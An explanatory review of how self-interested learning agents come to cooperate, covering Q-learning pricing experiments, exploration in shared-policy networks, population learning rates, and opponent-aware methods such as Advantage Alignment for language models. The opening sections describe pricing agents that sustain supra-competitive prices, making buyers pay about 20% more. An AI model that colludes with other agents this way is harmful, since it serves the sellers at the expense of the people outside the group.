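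Cooperation between sellers harms buyers. In this market each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. A later replication found an average price of about 1.78, so buyers paid roughly 20% more than the competitive price. The buyers are not learning agents in the game, and the joint optimum counts only the sellers' profits. A method that makes self-interested agents cooperate can therefore harm people outside the group.

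### Do the pricing agents really punish defection?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran that replication in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, training 1,024 pairs in nearly the same environment. They confirmed the high prices and the response to a price cut, but questioned the explanation. Prices averaged 0.67 on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

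When the researchers forced a firm to raise its price instead of cutting it, the rival still cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then returned to their old level. A deliberate punishment for undercutting would not normally follow a move towards the monopoly price. In 914 pairs, the frozen policies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 states. The return after a price cut is therefore weak evidence of why the agents respond as they do.

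Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same property in 92% of their sessions and took it to show that the agents could restart cooperation after any disruption. They also pointed out that after a small price cut, both firms cut further before recovering, which they found hard to explain as a mechanical return to the old prices. Both readings fit the price paths, so a better test is whether a firm could profit from a different deviation.

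Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each agent's best policy against its frozen partner. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in the original experiment. But an agent that could plan a whole series of prices would have raised its discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one agent could have gained by changing its policy, so those pairs were not at a Nash equilibrium. Their prices stayed high because exploration had ended before the agents discovered the better plan.

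The original experiment reported equilibrium play in about half of its sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the test, because they read the earlier calculation as checking one change at a time along the usual price path. Training may also have contributed, since their main runs stopped after two million steps, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited until policies had stayed unchanged for 100,000 periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by the original rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show how large the gap would be in general.

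They also paired frozen agents that had trained separately. The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so an agent's cooperation depended almost entirely on the partner it had trained with. The agents also failed to recognise a partner willing to enforce cooperation. When they faced a scripted seller that began cooperatively and would permanently punish any price cut, 77% of them cut their price within four periods.

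*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) also finds high prices in simpler pricing systems that have no means of punishing a rival. It describes Banchio and Mantegazza's result that slow learning can link two Q-learners' payoff estimates and sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though the link can disappear under other learning-rate rules.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that collusion usually disappears, and prices fall to the competitive level, when Q-learning agents use synchronous updating. This faster form of Q-learning corrects an agent's estimates both for the price it charged and for the prices it could have charged. The paper also cites an objection by den Boer and colleagues that firms might not choose Q-learning at all if a rival could exploit it during training.

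The high prices are well established for this algorithm and market, but the case for deliberate punishment is much weaker.

### Exploration can undermine cooperation

Exploration lets agents discover cooperation, but it also makes each agent a less reliable partner. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this trade-off with 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Each agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours and saw only its own last action and theirs. The agents shared one deep Q-network, trained on all their experience with a discount factor of 0.99.

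Each agent received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 1 + D and its partner received −D, so a larger D increased both the gain from defecting alone and the loss from cooperating alone. The researchers varied D from 0.10 to 0.40 and also varied the temperature, which controls how often agents choose an action with a lower estimated value. Each run had 95,000 training steps and 5,000 test steps, and each result is an average over 30 runs.

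Cooperation fell steadily as either exploration or D increased. At low exploration it stayed high even in fairly harsh games, but at higher exploration a small increase in D undermined it. The test used the same low temperature for every group, so the difference came from what the agents had learned, not from extra random actions during the test. The estimated values of cooperating and defecting also moved closer together as exploration increased.

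Weng and Lee attribute the decline mainly to the shared network, which has to learn from agents in many different situations at once. To test this, they divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. Cooperation in these groups partly recovered at high exploration, which supports their explanation. But cooperation was much lower overall with ten networks (they counted it as collapsed below 15%, compared with 55% for one network), so the experiment doesn't show that splitting the network would make a group more cooperative.

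Giving agents more information had a clearer benefit. When the network received both the current temperature and a signal of training progress, cooperation no longer declined as exploration increased. With only one of these inputs, cooperation improved only at certain levels of exploration. Four defecting neighbours can mean different things early and late in training, and the added inputs help the network tell those situations apart.

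More exploration doesn't always reduce cooperation. In the pricing experiment, profits tended to be highest when agents explored extensively and learned slowly, although they eventually fell if agents explored too much or learned too slowly. Exploration in that experiment faded almost to zero before the agents settled. Random variation can also help learners leave a bad equilibrium. Geng and colleagues started Q-learners at mutual defection in a stag hunt. The learners switched to cooperation sooner when each update used a smaller batch of experience, which made the estimate noisier.

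### Fast and slow learners in a population

A pair of selfish learners and a large population can reach different outcomes, even with the same game and learning rule. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 agents playing repeated donation games with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Each agent followed the gradient of its own average payoff against the whole population.

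Each strategy had two numbers: p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly an agent reciprocates. If x₁ and x₂ are the long-run cooperation rates of agents 1 and 2, then

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁

and agent 1's average payoff per round is

U₁ = bx₂ − cx₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁

Agent 1 gains by cooperating more whenever r₂ is above c/b. If agent 2 ignores what agent 1 does, r₂ is 0 and each extra unit of cooperation lowers agent 1's payoff by c. If agent 2 reciprocates, agent 1 gets back part of the benefit it provided, so it can learn to cooperate more while following only its own payoff.

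With random starting strategies, the average agent reciprocates too little, and everyone initially becomes less forgiving. The outcome then depends on learning rates:

| Learning rates | Final strategy | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.2 | Always defect | about 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39 | Generous tit-for-tat | about 0.5 |

Generous tit-for-tat almost always cooperates after cooperation and, in this game, cooperates about half the time after defection, earning close to the maximum payoff. Some slow learners that started with a high probability of cooperating after cooperation (p) had barely changed by the time forgiveness collapsed across the population. Because they still reciprocated, cooperation eventually became worthwhile for the others.

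Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had started with varied rates still reached cooperation if everyone was then given the same rate, provided it was low enough. Varying the rates in a population that had started with a uniform rate still led to defection. The strategies that survived the early decline therefore mattered more than the learning rates used later.

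Varied rates also helped cooperation recover. After the researchers disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, those with varied rates returned to full reciprocity in all 500 simulations, while those with uniform rates did so in none of their 500. Small random errors in the updates led even a population with uniform rates to cooperate. Two noisy learners still ended in mutual defection, which matches earlier findings for pairs.

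A population doesn't guarantee cooperation. Groups of ten agents had mixed outcomes, while groups of 1,000 almost predictably reached either defection or cooperation, depending on b/c and the spread of learning rates. The agents had exact gradients and only two numbers to learn, which makes their task far simpler than IPPO's. Nobody has shown that giving neural-network agents different learning rates would have the same effect.

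Cooperation also depends on how many learners interact at one time. Geng and colleagues studied a public goods game, in which contributions are multiplied and then divided equally among the participants. The multiplier was 2.8 in the good state and 1.2 in the degraded one, and a larger share of defectors made degradation more likely. By their formula, unconditional cooperation is stable in groups of up to four when γ is near 1. In a larger group, each participant has less influence over the next state and gets back a smaller share of its own contribution. In simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

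Agents that seldom meet the same partner again can use reputations instead of direct memory. If everyone cooperates only with partners in good standing, a defector loses later help from other agents. In one such model, Geng and colleagues found that this strategy is stable when γv > c/b, where v is the probability of seeing a partner's reputation. A lower v makes this condition harder to meet, just as impatience does. In their simulation, agents always defected against partners with bad reputations and learned only how to treat those with good ones, so it didn't test whether agents would learn to punish.

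### Learning that takes account of other learners

An independent learner's actions affect what its partner learns, but its updates ignore this effect. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which includes the partner's learning in an agent's update. If defecting now would teach the partner to defect later, a LOLA agent counts that future loss against defecting. Piche and colleagues report that LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters in the agent's network, which makes it impractical for language models.

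Meulemans and colleagues reduced the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning by having one agent learn over a long series of games during which its partners also update their policies. The agent is still selfish and tries to steer its partners' learning to its own advantage. Partners usually learn from a batch of B games at once, so an action in one game has only about 1/B of the influence on their next update, but that update changes their behaviour in all B games. The researchers' method, COALA-PG, therefore gives each action credit for later rewards across the whole batch. It led to cooperation in standard social dilemmas without access to the partners' policies or learning rules.

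Advantage Alignment is a cheaper method that changes only the advantage in a policy-gradient update. In the two-player form that Piche and colleagues used for language models, agent 1 replaces its advantage at round t with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) S₁(t), where S₁(t) = γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …

Each part has a distinct role:

- A₁(t) is agent 1's ordinary advantage, the only part that an independent learner uses.
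- A₂(t) is the same quantity for agent 2. It is positive when the round's actions were good for agent 2.
- S₁(t) adds up agent 1's earlier advantages, with more weight on recent rounds. It is positive if agent 1 has lately done better than expected.
- β sets the strength of the added term. At β = 0 the method becomes ordinary independent learning.
- The extra γ discounts the added term as a whole.

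The product of A₂(t) and S₁(t) makes agent 1 reciprocate. Agent 1 becomes more likely to repeat actions that help agent 2 if it has done well recently, and actions that hurt agent 2 if it has done badly. The derivation assumes that agent 2 tends to choose actions with higher estimated returns. Rewarding agent 2 now raises the estimated return of its earlier actions, so agent 1 benefits from rewarding behaviour that helped agent 1.

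For example, suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +2 for agent 2. An independent learner uses only the −1 and cooperates less. If agent 1's advantage was +1 in the previous round and 0 before that, S₁ is 0.9 and the added term is 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.62. The total is −1 + 1.62 = 0.62, so agent 1 cooperates more. If the previous advantage was −1 instead, the total is −2.62 and agent 1 learns to withhold cooperation.

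Piche and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and trained each version with three random seeds. The table gives average rewards per round for Qwen-2.5-7B in the three games described earlier, where training with GRPO on individual rewards led to greedy play.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
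| Without the added term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group average | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Greedy play, for comparison | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation yields 3 and mutual defection yields 1, so the added term accounts for almost all of the difference. The other components mattered in particular games. Play in Split No-Comm became greedy again without earlier versions of the model as partners, and learning in Trust-and-Split stalled without GRPO's comparison with the group average.

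In Split No-Comm, the Advantage Alignment models earned 134 when paired with a model that always cooperated, while their partner earned 102.7. New models trained on their own reward against fixed Advantage Alignment models learned to cooperate, unlike those trained against the fixed 120-billion-parameter model.

The method still ended in greedy play in two of eight seeds. With another model family, Olmo3, it broke down in all three seeds, with malformed output. All the games had two players. Training also requires A₂(t), which depends on the other agent's rewards. A single developer training both agents can supply this information, but competing firms might not share it. After training, the models act only on what they observe.

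### Which conditions favour cooperation?

The table covers self-interested agents in games where they could all gain from cooperation.

| Condition | Effect on cooperation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past actions | Makes retaliation possible, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. Agents may still settle on defection. | Strong in simple games, from proofs and simulations. Weaker for the claim that pricing agents learn to punish. |
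| Higher discount factor | Helps if defection brings a later loss. Makes greed more attractive if it brings a later gain, as in the dictator game. | Strong in simple games, with exact thresholds. Simulations mostly agree. |
| More exploration | Mixed. It can reveal cooperation or a profitable defection, and it makes partners less predictable. | Moderate. Simulations show effects in both directions. |
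| Population | Varied learning rates or small random errors can help a large population. Larger interacting groups make cooperation harder. | Moderate for group size. Limited for learning rates, with one study of very simple strategies. |
| Awareness of others' learning | Helps agents learn to reciprocate. | Moderate. Removing the added term restored greedy play in three language-model games, but with few seeds and one model family. |
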